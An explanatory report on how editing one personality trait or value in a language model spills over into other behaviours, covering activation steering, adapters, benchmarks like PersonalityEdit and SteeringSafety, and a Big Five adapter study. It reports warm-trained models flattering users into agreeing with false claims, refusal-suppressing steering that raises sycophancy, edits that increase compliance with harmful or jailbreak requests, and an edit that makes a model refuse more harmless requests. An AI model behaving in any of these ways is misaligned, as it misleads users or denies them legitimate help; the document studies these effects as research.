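# Spillover from editing one personality trait or value in a language model

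## How a model's traits are edited and what can move with them

Spillover in a language model is a change in anything other than the trait a developer set out to edit. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write warmer answers, and the warm versions made more factual errors than the originals. When a user mentions feeling down and suggests that the Earth is flat, the original model's answer corrects the mistake, while the warm model's answer sympathises and agrees.

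Companies routinely edit a model's character because it affects whether people trust an assistant and keep using it. The results can be hard to foresee. Frising and Balcells (2025) recall in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* that a change to OpenAI's training made GPT-4o so flattering that the company had to fix it. In this report, an edit is any deliberate change to a model's dispositions, and the target trait is the trait or value the editor wants to change. The neighbourhood of the edit is everything researchers then check for spillover, including both what should change with the target and what should stay the same.

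### Traits and values as tendencies in answers

Calling a model agreeable means that, across many prompts, its answers score higher for agreeableness than another model's answers or its own answers before an edit. The label describes the model's output and doesn't imply that the model has feelings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) define dispositions as the underlying tendencies that shape responses, and they do not address the question of sentience.

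*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. If a user complains about a poor fit at work and the answer suggests reshaping the role, the answer expresses the value of personal agency, whether or not it uses those words. The study found 3,307 distinct values in about 308,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and which ones appeared depended heavily on the task. So a score for a trait or value is always an average over a particular set of prompts, and a different set may give a different score.

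Most experiments on personality use traits from psychology, usually the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (some researchers score the last one in reverse and call it emotional stability). Each trait has recognisable signs in text, which *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) takes from earlier research on human writing. The table pairs those signs with an illustrative answer to the question "I've been offered a job in another city. Should I take it?"

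| Trait | Typical language | An answer that would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | intellectual and cultural terms | "Think of it as a chance to live differently. What could you learn there that you can't learn here?" |
| Conscientiousness | words about achievement, little impulsiveness | "Work out a budget, read the contract closely, and set yourself a deadline for deciding." |
| Extraversion | social words, positive emotion | "How exciting! Go and meet the team, and get everyone you know there to show you around!" |
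| Agreeableness | communal and affectionate words | "That's a hard choice. Let's find what would be best for you and the people close to you." |
| Neuroticism | frequent negative emotion | "This worries me. What if the job falls through after you've given up your flat?" |

### Four ways to make an edit

The easiest edit changes only the text the model receives. A system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, can describe the desired character. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, wrote such descriptions from 104 trait adjectives and graded each trait at nine levels. Examples can have a similar effect. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, put eight question-and-answer pairs that display the target trait before the real question. Prompts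 are flexible but brittle, and a user who knows how can often get a model to disregard them.

Activation steering works inside the model while it runs. At every layer, and for every token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to produce the next token. To find the numbers that go with a trait, a researcher runs the model on answers that show a lot of the trait and on answers that show little of it, records the activations h at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

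v = (mean of h over high-trait answers) − (mean of h over low-trait answers)

The result v is the trait direction, and the recipe goes by the name "difference of means". During later use, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations:

h → h + αv

A positive α pushes the answers toward the trait, a negative α pushes them away, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the high-trait answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2), and the low-trait answers give (1, 1) and (1, 3), with a mean of (1, 2). Then v = (3, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 5). The second number varied between answers but had the same mean in both groups, so the second entry of v is 0.

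That cancellation makes the method precise, but anything that differs systematically between the two groups stays in v, wanted or not. If the agreeable answers are also longer, v will partly represent length. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, guarded against this by using pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, adding their "survival instinct" direction raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.35 to 0.63, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.28. The sycophancy direction hardly worked on the same kind of test, where adding it changed the probability from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers degraded the quality of the text, which limits how large α can be in practice.

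Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated this recipe by generating the contrasting prompts from a written description of the trait. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses difference of means as a simple and well-supported choice. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds a useful check by comparing each direction with random vectors of the same length. If a random vector changes the behaviour just as much, the change can't be attributed to the trait direction in particular, and the same reasoning applies to spillover.

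Fine-tuning continues the model's training, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Hunter and colleagues used only 50 examples per trait. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores given to its own answers. The same researchers used an algorithm called GRPO, which had the model produce eight answers to each prompt, scored each answer for the trait, and adjusted the weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. Training takes more resources than prompting or steering, but the change holds across a broad range of inputs and doesn't have to be reapplied.

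An adapter keeps the trained change separate from the original weights. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction needs about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Much ordinary fine-tuning already uses adapters because this takes fewer resources. Adapters are interesting as edits because their corrections can be scaled and combined after training. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trains one adapter to raise or lower each Big Five trait, and a user can then run the model with W + sΔW, where s = 0.5 applies half the edit and s = −1 inverts it. Adding two corrections combines two edits. Researchers also change weights directly in other ways, such as averaging the weights of two versions of a model.

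### Questionnaires and judge models

Besides a target trait and a method, a researcher needs trait scores from before and after the edit. In its simplest form, the spillover onto trait B from an edit of trait A is B's score after the edit minus B's score before it.

Personality questionnaires are one source of scores. The model rates how accurately a statement such as "I value cooperation over competition" describes it, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some statements are reversed, so agreeing with "I feel little concern for others" lowers the agreeableness score, and a rating of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4 before averaging. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each statement separately so that earlier statements could not affect later ratings, and used the rating to which the model assigned the highest probability. Their main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, 60 for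 each Big Five trait.

Researchers disagree about whether these ratings measure a trait at all. Serapio-García and colleagues judged them reliable and valid for some models under some prompts, with better evidence for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* and concluded that response bias drives the answers more than any trait does. For example, a model that rates every statement 4 out of 5 scores a consistent 4 for agreeableness on ten statements worded in the agreeable direction. If five of those statements are worded in the opposite direction instead, its average falls to 3 and its answers to the two halves contradict each other. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026)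 takes a middle position. It finds that repeated tests yield stable, model-specific profiles, but that these profiles vary with language and format and describe responses, not inner states.

A model's self-ratings may also not match its conduct. Taubenfeld and colleagues turned questionnaire items into realistic requests for advice and compared 25 models' recommendations with their self-ratings. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive option. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise reports that self-rated traits do not consistently predict behaviour on other tasks.

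Comparing scores from before and after an edit removes any bias that stays constant, but the edit may change the bias itself. Training for agreeableness could plausibly make a model more inclined to agree with any statement, which would look like spillover onto every trait whose items are mostly worded so that agreeing moves the score in the same direction.

For this reason, many experiments use judge models, which are language models that score another model's free-form answers. In Hunter and colleagues' procedure, the judge first checks whether an answer contains any evidence about the trait. If it does, the judge scores it from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. A second judge model ranked 1,200 of the same answers very similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but the researchers compared the scores with human ratings only in spot checks. Two judges can agree because they make the same mistake,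 such as rating any friendly-sounding answer as kind. To limit confusion between traits, the team also scored its example answers on all the other traits and replaced questions that mixed several. On balance, judged answers are better evidence of spillover than self-ratings because they are based on the kind of answers a user would receive.

### Correlation, cosine similarity and factor analysis

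Correlation is one of three pieces of mathematics that recur in this research. It measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and ranges from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose four edited models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for agreeableness and 2, 1, 4 and 3 for honesty. The more agreeable models tend to be more honest, with exceptions, and the correlation is 0.6. Pearson's version, r, uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's, ρ, uses only their rank order. Spearman's ρ would therefore still be 0.6 if the third honesty score were 40 instead of 4.

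Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5, the result is 24/25 = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, so the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), and moving along one makes no progress along the other. Opposite vectors score −1. Researchers apply the measure to trait directions, and to whole adapters by writing out all of an adapter's weight changes as one long vector. A cosine of 0 between two trait directions does not guarantee that steering along one will leave the other trait unchanged in the model's answer, because there are many layers of computation between the steering and the answer.

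Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations among many measures and looks for a smaller number of hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced it. Suppose kindness and patience correlate at 0.81, boldness and risk-taking also correlate at 0.81, and every other pair correlates at 0. Two unrelated factors, one behind each pair, reproduce this table. Each measure has a "loading" of 0.9 on its own factor, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The Big Five came from this kind of analysis of human data. The analysis only groups the measures, so a person has to name each factor by looking at which measures load on it.

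### Implied and unexpected spillover

Some spillover follows from the meaning of the target trait. A kinder model insults people less, and if it didn't, one would doubt that the edit had worked. But if a kinder model also gets more facts wrong, that change doesn't follow from the meaning of kindness. Hunter and colleagues make this distinction too. They consider power-seeking and self-preservation intrinsically related, so one should expect them to move together, but they see no such reason for training a model to be spiteful to change its style of reasoning. Their totals count both kinds of spillover alike, so a single number for how far an edit spread doesn't separate the expected changes from the unexpected ones.

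An effect is "unexpected" here if the meaning of the edited trait doesn't imply it, even if somebody predicted it. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that training a model to be warmer would make it less accurate. They argued that warm language in human writing tends to occur alongside tact and the avoidance of contradiction, so a model trained toward warmth would pick those up too. This prediction is based on patterns in text. Being warm doesn't imply being inaccurate, since a doctor can be warm and still correct a patient's mistake.

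A workable test is to ask whether a model could have the target trait in full without the accompanying change. The answer depends on how the editor defined the trait, and a single definition can imply opposite changes. The description of agreeableness used for the adapters in *Persona Cartography* includes trust and compliance, but also altruism and concern for others. A more agreeable model might therefore help more readily with a harmful request because it is compliant, or less readily because it cares about the victim.

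## Deciding what an edit should leave alone: PersonalityEdit and SteeringSafety

To test an edit for spillover, researchers must decide where to look and which changes to count as faults. This is fairly easy for facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Rome, "is located in" and Italy. An edit replaces the object and should leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged, a property researchers call locality or specificity.

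### Locality in fact editing

Suppose an editor changes a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Write f(s, r) for the model's answer about relation r of subject s before the edit, and f′(s, r) for its answer afterwards. Two of the conditions in *UniEdit* (2025) then become:

f′(Eiffel Tower, r) = f(Eiffel Tower, r) for every relation r except location

f′(s, location) = f(s, location) for every subject s except the tower and Rome

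An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location shouldn't change a model's answers about the tower's height or architect, or about where other buildings are. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) tests neighbouring subjects such as the Louvre and finds that even a single edit can badly damage the model's answers about them when the edited subject appears earlier in the prompt.

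An edit to one fact should also change some related facts. If an edit moves a tower to Rome, for example, the model should also place the tower in Italy. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) therefore uses one list for facts to preserve and another for facts that should change. When the edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump, the country's capital, currency, language and continent go on the first list, and anything that follows from the change goes on the second. We can nearly always use logic to decide which list a fact belongs on.

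Even for factual edits, a high locality score can be misleading. An edit that fails completely leaves every neighbouring fact unchanged and scores 100%, so *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) disregards locality scores when the edit had little success.

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) applied the format of fact editing to moral judgements. One of its edits makes a model complete "cheating on an exam" with "creativity" instead of "dishonesty", and extra prompts check that unrelated judgements stay the same. But the edit doesn't logically determine whether the model should now count copying a friend's homework as creative too.

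The difficulty is greater with a trait, because there is no single answer to replace. In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) edit personality with the same tool others use for facts. The subject of their edit is "I" instead of, say, "France", and the new object completes a sentence such as "I usually feel more persuaded by". The first of the two conditions above, which protects neighbouring facts, would then require everything else the model says about itself to stay fixed. But the edit is meant to change how the model answers in general, so under that condition a successful edit would count as damage.

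### PersonalityEdit: one trait on one topic

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, worked around this by tying each trait to a topic. Their benchmark, PersonalityEdit, has 2,000 topics, such as Coldplay and the French town of Arras. It covers extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which the team chose because they show clearly in opinions and are easy to tell apart. GPT-4 wrote 18,000 short opinions, each expressing one trait on one topic. The extraverted opinion of Arras is that it's worth a visit, while the neurotic one is that even beautiful places don't always bring happiness. People inspected the opinions on 200 topics, and the team trained a small classifier on the better ones. The team used this classifier to filter the remaining opinions and later to label the models' own answers.

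Each edit paired one topic with one trait. After an edit for Coldplay and neuroticism, the model should sound neurotic when asked what it thinks of Coldplay and answer as before about everything else. Two scores used the probabilities that the edited model assigned to the prewritten opinions. "Edit success" covered the edited topic, and "drawdown" measured unwanted change on the other topics. Three more scores used newly written answers to measure how often the classifier found the target trait, how far its output had moved toward that trait, and how much GPT-4's rating of the trait had risen on a scale from 1 to 5.

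On Llama 2 7B Chat, a weight-editing method called MEND looks local, with a drawdown of only 0.79, largely because it had so little effect. Even after the team removed incoherent answers, the classifier found the target trait in just 30% of the rest, about what guessing among three traits would give. Putting worked examples in the prompt reached 72% with a drawdown of 14.11, and a plain instruction reached 68.5% with a drawdown of 23.83.

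Drawdown was also the only check on anything outside the target. The classifier gives each answer one of three labels, so it can't show that a neurotic answer about Coldplay has also become less agreeable, and it has no labels for openness or conscientiousness. No score separated the trait from the opinion, either. After an edit toward neuroticism, a model described Justin Bieber's music as a bit down and pointed out that many people are more successful. That could be a gloomier way of talking or a lower opinion of Bieber.

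In 2025, work on personality editing stopped tying edits to a topic and began testing the edited models' abilities. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) reused the PersonalityEdit data but changed the model's activations at every layer as it generated text. They tested the edited models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score fell from 64.8% to between 63.2% and 63.5%, compared with about 59% after editing with MEND. Hwang and colleagues used only 12 edited sentences per trait, mostly for the Myers-Briggs personality types, and tested naturalness, coherence and coding. Most of their edits to Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed these scores little, but the edit toward "perceiving", a preference for spontaneity over planning, lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5 and the coding score from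 0.14 to 0.10.

Both teams also tested the edit while prompting the model to show a different personality. This is a harder test of the target trait, but the main results of both papers still leave out how each edit affected other traits, political opinions and refusals.

### SteeringSafety: a few edits and many checks

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of behaviours for side effects, although they edited safety behaviours and not personality traits. They used activation steering for five separate edits: one to suppress refusal, two to reduce intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and two to reduce implicit and explicit bias. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the text the model has been given, and an extrinsic one is an invented claim with no support anywhere. Implicit bias means choosing stereotyped answers, and explicit bias means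 agreeing with toxic statements about a group. After each edit, the team tested all these behaviours along with social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, everyday morality and political views, using 18 datasets. The main models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are small by current standards.

Three of the five steering methods start from a difference of means. CAA, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, adds a multiple of that direction. DIM removes whatever part of the activation lies along it. With a direction d of length 1:

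h → h − (h · d)d

If d = (1, 0), an activation of (2, 5) becomes (0, 5). ACE then adds back the average amount of d in the contrasting examples, so if that average is 1, the result is (1, 5). Of the other two methods, PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most.

Siu and colleagues call spillover "entanglement" and compute it from the change on each of the n datasets outside the target:

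entanglement = √( (1/n) × sum of (score after − score before)² )

Changes of −6, 0 and +8 points have a root mean square of √(100/3), or about 5.8 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes more weight. The team also split the sum of squares into harmful and beneficial parts. In this example, if higher scores are better, the harmful share is 36%. Across all the main experiments, the harmful share was 84%.

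| Behaviour checked | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Morality | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | target | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | target |
| Refusal | target | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

These are entanglement scores in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. Suppressing refusal had the widest effects. It made models more sycophantic and more inclined to cultivate a false friendship with the user, and nearly all of the change in social behaviour was for the worse. Morality scores fell sharply in Llama but hardly at all in Qwen. But most of the change in honesty and factual accuracy was an improvement.

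Reducing intrinsic hallucination shifted the models' political views, which the table leaves out. Gemma moved to the left and Llama to the right, and across the experiments the shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward. In Qwen, lowering implicit bias could raise explicit bias. Under two of the methods, an edit meant to improve Llama's moral judgement increased both kinds of bias. None of these effects follows from the meaning of the target, and their direction often depended on the model, so a result from one model is a poor predictor of the result in another.

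Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, and the answers were judged by GPT-4o, which agrees moderately with people on this kind of task. Siu and colleagues treat the results as trends. The political result needs more caution. In the standard setting, two-thirds of Llama's written answers weren't valid choices, so the team compared the probabilities of the two answer letters instead. A shift in those probabilities may never appear in the text a user reads.

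### The KL filter and conditional steering

The standard setting already included a safeguard. For each candidate edit, the team ran the model on ordinary instructions and compared its next-token probabilities with and without steering. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p/q)

Here p and q are a token's probabilities in the two cases, and identical predictions give 0. The filter rejected any edit with an average above 0.1. If a model gives two tokens 50% each, an edit that shifts them to 70% and 30% scores about 0.09 and passes, while one that shifts them to 75% and 25% scores about 0.14 and fails. For DIM on Gemma, no refusal edit passed. Without the filter, edits to refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

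Conditional steering drops the filter and instead decides for each prompt whether to steer. It compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector representing the kind of prompt the edit is for, and steers only if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. For refusal, this matched the unfiltered edits in strength while keeping entanglement close to the filtered level. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions were so similar to ordinary instructions that steering switched on when it shouldn't have. Even with this control, reducing intrinsic hallucination made Llama more likely to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and less moral. A personality trait would probably be a hard case too, because it is supposed to show in ordinary conversation, so there is no distinctive kind of prompt to detect.

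### Five rings around a trait edit

PersonalityEdit looked at other topics and SteeringSafety looked at other behaviours, and a trait edit needs both kinds of check. One way to organise the checks is to start with the trait itself and move on to things less and less related to it.

Suppose an assistant praises every manuscript it reviews, so its developer lowers its agreeableness to get franker criticism. The developer wants less compliance and flattery but the same concern for the writer.

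| Ring | Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, new situations | Criticism of essays, code and business plans becomes franker too | The assistant is still gentle when a user asks for that |
| Related traits | Less flattery, more open disagreement | Honesty, diligence, calmness, concern for the user |
| Unrelated opinions | Blunter wording | Political positions, and which of two manuscripts it prefers |
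| Safety behaviour | Less apologetic refusals | Which requests it refuses, and its treatment of social groups |
| Abilities | Nothing | Arithmetic, factual knowledge, coding |

This developer would still want the edited model to be gentle when a user asks for it. The 2025 papers by Ju and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues instead count it as a success when an edited model resists an instruction to behave differently. In a writing assistant, that resistance could be a defect.

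Training each of 24 traits in turn and scoring all the others shows far more about spillover to related traits than a classifier with three labels does. Judging the model's answers also avoids the response bias of questionnaires.

To test whether an edit has changed the assistant's opinions or only its tone, the developer could have it compare pairs of manuscripts before and after the edit. If it rates every manuscript lower after the edit but still prefers the same one in each pair, it has become harsher without changing its judgement.

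A test of refusals needs both harmful requests that the assistant should decline and harmless ones that it should accept. A less compliant model could refuse more of both, which would look like an improvement if the test had only harmful requests.

Checking whether an edit has harmed a model's abilities also takes more than one test. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, lowered agreeableness in Llama 3 8B Instruct in two ways. An existing method that changes about 21,000 neurons cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 75% to 42%. Their own method, which changes 746 neurons, raised mathematics accuracy by one point but lowered the score on a trivia test from 66% to 58%. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed that drop.

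### Whether the border is a matter of values

Another developer would fill in that table differently, and no experiment could prove either developer wrong. A company that sells a debating partner might want the disagreement to extend to politics. Siu and colleagues face the same problem when they split entanglement into harm and benefit, because the split requires a preferred direction for every score. They left out political views. Including them would have meant calling either a leftward or a rightward shift harmful.

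The objection is right that values affect where researchers draw the border between intended changes and spillover, but the size of a change can still be measured. Once the prompts and scoring method are fixed, researchers can measure a ten-point fall in an assistant's refusal rate whether or not they approve of it. Values also affect the choice of tests, since nobody finds spillover in a behaviour they didn't check. Researchers can address this by writing down the border before making the edit, then publishing every change with its sign, including the changes they wanted. A reader who would have drawn the border elsewhere can then re-sort the same numbers, which a single entanglement score doesn't allow.

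## Ten adapters, each trained to raise or lower one Big Five trait

*Persona Cartography* trained ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each Big Five trait. It also trained an eleventh, the control, with instructions to change none of the traits. It scored each edit on the target trait and on the other four, then ran a shorter version of the experiment on five Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

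### From a written character to an adapter

The training method comes from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which used it to give models characters such as "humorous" or "loving". The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, the model to be edited, answers the same prompts without the constitution. Training then makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers and less likely to produce its own.

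This step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of answers, let c be the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and r the same change for the rejected one. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(β(c − r)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises c to 5 and lowers r to −5, the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends on the contrast between the two answers, so the student can learn anything that regularly distinguishes them.

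In the next stage, the student, now in character, writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on all of them.

*Persona Cartography* kept both stages but used simpler constitutions. Each one describes the assistant as high (or low) on the target trait, rules out the opposite, and adds that the assistant doesn't vary on the other four traits. The low-conscientiousness version includes "unprepared, ineffective, self-doubting", and its training prompts include "How do I stop missing deadlines at work?"

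The main change was to have the teacher write the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. The team found that this reduced the correlations between traits and helped the raising and lowering adapters push in opposite directions. This is probably because, in the original method, one answer comes from GLM and the other from Llama, so they differ in length, formatting and other habits as well as in the trait. Those habits stay the same whichever trait the constitution describes, so all ten adapters would learn them. When one model writes both answers, most of that difference cancels, much as it does in a well-matched difference of means. The adapters' weights fit this explanation. Along the main directions in which the adapters varied, each raising adapter lay on the opposite side of the original model from its lowering partner. This pattern was missing when the student wrote the rejected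 answers.

The teacher's associations between traits don't cancel out. If GLM's extraverted answers are also warmer than its introverted ones, the student learns both differences, regardless of any instruction in the constitution to hold the other traits constant. Adapters trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher behaved much the same, so the spillover probably isn't due to a quirk of GLM. But both teachers could have learned the same associations from human writing.

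### How far the other traits moved

According to the judge models, each of the ten Llama adapters moved its target trait in the intended direction and moved it more than any other trait, but also moved at least one other trait.

An outside project repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.5 4B and published the change in each trait. For *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, it reworded the original constitutions and trained ten new adapters, using only the preference stage. Its judge scored emotional stability and intellect, which appear below as neuroticism (sign reversed) and openness. Each number is the change as a percentage of the room left on the judge's scale, and the target trait is in bold.

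| Adapter | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise openness | **+68** | −35 | −7 | −6 | +13 |
| Lower openness | **−23** | −13 | −4 | −16 | +5 |
| Raise conscientiousness | −8 | **+35** | −4 | −5 | −8 |
| Lower conscientiousness | −27 | **−48** | −20 | −7 | +33 |
| Raise extraversion | −28 | −35 | **+64** | +39 | +12 |
| Lower extraversion | −6 | −9 | **−21** | −4 | −27 |
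| Raise agreeableness | −27 | −26 | +7 | **+60** | −19 |
| Lower agreeableness | −10 | −10 | −11 | **−36** | −1 |
| Raise neuroticism | −16 | −22 | −12 | 0 | **+26** |
| Lower neuroticism | −15 | −6 | −7 | −8 | **−10** |

All ten adapters moved their target trait in the intended direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. Some of the spillover may come from how the judge scores answers. The adapter trained to lower extraversion reduced neuroticism even more than extraversion, perhaps because quiet answers and calm answers look alike.

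The table gives each change as a percentage of the room the score had to move in that direction, so equal percentages can be different numbers of points. The judge rated answers from 1 to 7, and Qwen started at 5.59 for conscientiousness, with 1.41 points above and 4.59 below. A change of +35 is therefore a rise of about half a point, while −35 is a fall of 1.6 points. The adapter for higher openness looks in the table as if it mainly affected openness, but it raised openness by 1.0 point and lowered conscientiousness by 1.6. Measured in points, only six of the ten adapters clearly moved their target trait most. *Persona Cartography* also plots each change as a share of the maximum, and Llama's openness started at 2 on a scale from −4 to 4, so its adapters for Llama might also look less specific to their targets in points.

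These figures come from one training run per adapter and only 24 test prompts, so small differences between cells mean little. The broad pattern is more reliable. In *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), the same project built the ten edits in three other ways, mostly by combining adapters for single adjectives, and seven or eight of the ten still changed their target trait more than any other.

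### Scaling, inverting and adding adapters

Across all six models in *Persona Cartography*, the target trait moved fairly steadily as an adapter's scale increased. Inverting an adapter also worked as a way to move the trait in the opposite direction. Gemma 3 27B expresses increasing frustration over eight turns of an impossible puzzle, and the inverted higher-neuroticism adapter affected this in much the same way as the lower-neuroticism adapter.

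Adapters can produce similar behaviour without their weights being exact opposites. In the Qwen replication, the absolute cosine similarity between the raising and lowering adapters for a given trait was between 0.13 and 0.43, whereas exact opposites would reach 1. Inverting an adapter is therefore a different edit from training the opposite adapter, and the two may spill over differently.

If adapters combined perfectly, two together would change each trait by the sum of their separate changes. The team tested this on Llama with one adapter that lowers conscientiousness and another that raises extraversion. Together they changed conscientiousness about as much as the first did alone and extraversion about as much as the second did alone. The changes in openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict. The paper's description of the adapters as approximately additive therefore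 fits the two target traits better than it fits the spillover.

The Qwen project's *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026) reports larger errors for ten mixtures of Big Five directions, each direction averaged from many adjective adapters. For the typical mixture, the additive prediction was off by 53% of the predicted change, about 2.5 times what noise in the judge's scores would explain. The weight changes add exactly, but a model's answers aren't a linear function of its weights, and a judge's scale has a maximum and a minimum.

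Applying the adapters at larger scales also reduces accuracy. *Persona Cartography* gave Llama five adapters at once, one per trait, at random scales, and tested it on the MMLU exam questions. Accuracy probably drops little while the five scales add up to less than about 2. Above that, a serious loss becomes much more likely, although it depends on which adapters are involved. A developer who wants to set all five traits on Llama can therefore apply each adapter at only about 0.4, where 1 is full strength. Larger models lost much less accuracy.

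### Agreeableness and harmful requests

Agreeableness in these constitutions covers both compliance and concern for others. Lowering it made Llama comply more often on CoCoNot, a test of whether models go along with requests they should decline. The adapter may have weakened concern for possible victims more than it weakened obedience to the user, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

The team also used WildJailbreak, which contains both harmless requests and harmful ones written to get past a model's refusals. Raising agreeableness made Llama comply with fewer of the harmful requests but refuse more of the harmless ones. Raising conscientiousness had only small effects on either. With both adapters together, Llama complied with fewer harmful requests and refused hardly any more of the harmless ones.

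Simple addition wouldn't have predicted that improvement. Conscientiousness had a negligible effect on harmless requests when applied alone, so adding it at full strength should have left the extra refusals in place. The adapters may interact, or the gain may partly reflect the scales the team chose for the combination. Either way, this is a useful pairing found by testing one 8-billion-parameter model, and it may not carry over to others. (How refusal relates to a model's persona in general is a separate matter.)

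### The control adapter

The control adapter went through the same training, with a constitution telling the model not to vary on any Big Five trait. It still changed the model's behaviour. On Gemma, it affected frustration with the impossible puzzle. On Llama, it changed how often the model apologises when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, almost as much as the adapter for higher agreeableness did.

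Without the control, the apology result would look like clear and plausible spillover from agreeableness, since agreeable people tend to give way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model apologises needlessly 40% of the time, the control 60% and the agreeable version 64%. The agreeable version is 24 points above the original but only 4 above the control, so agreeableness accounts for 4 points. The other 20 are drift, the change that training produces whichever trait it targets.

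The Qwen table also shows signs of drift. Every adapter lowered conscientiousness except the one trained to raise it, and the same is true of openness. Raising extraversion reduced conscientiousness by 35, and lowering extraversion reduced it by 9. A link between the two traits can't easily explain both drops. If the two adapters are equally strong, the average of their effects (−22) estimates the drift, and half the difference (13 in either direction) estimates the part that depends on extraversion. Some of this apparent drift could be a ceiling effect. Qwen started high on both conscientiousness and openness, so almost any disturbance would be more likely to lower them than to raise them.

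The result on compliance with harmful requests holds up better under this check. Lowering agreeableness increased compliance and raising it reduced compliance, so a change common to all the adapters can't explain both effects.

Part of the drift probably comes from the self-reflection stage. The Qwen project ran that stage for 134 traits and found that every resulting adapter had a cosine similarity of about 0.39 with one shared direction, which means about 15% of each adapter (0.39 squared) lay along it. When the researchers steered the unedited model along that direction, its reply to one request changed from "Here are a few options for the message" to "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The share of first-person answers in character rose from zero to 46%. Training on thousands of self-descriptions apparently teaches a model to talk about itself, whatever trait they describe. The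 project had not yet run the stage without a trait, which would show whether training on any text the model wrote has the same effect.

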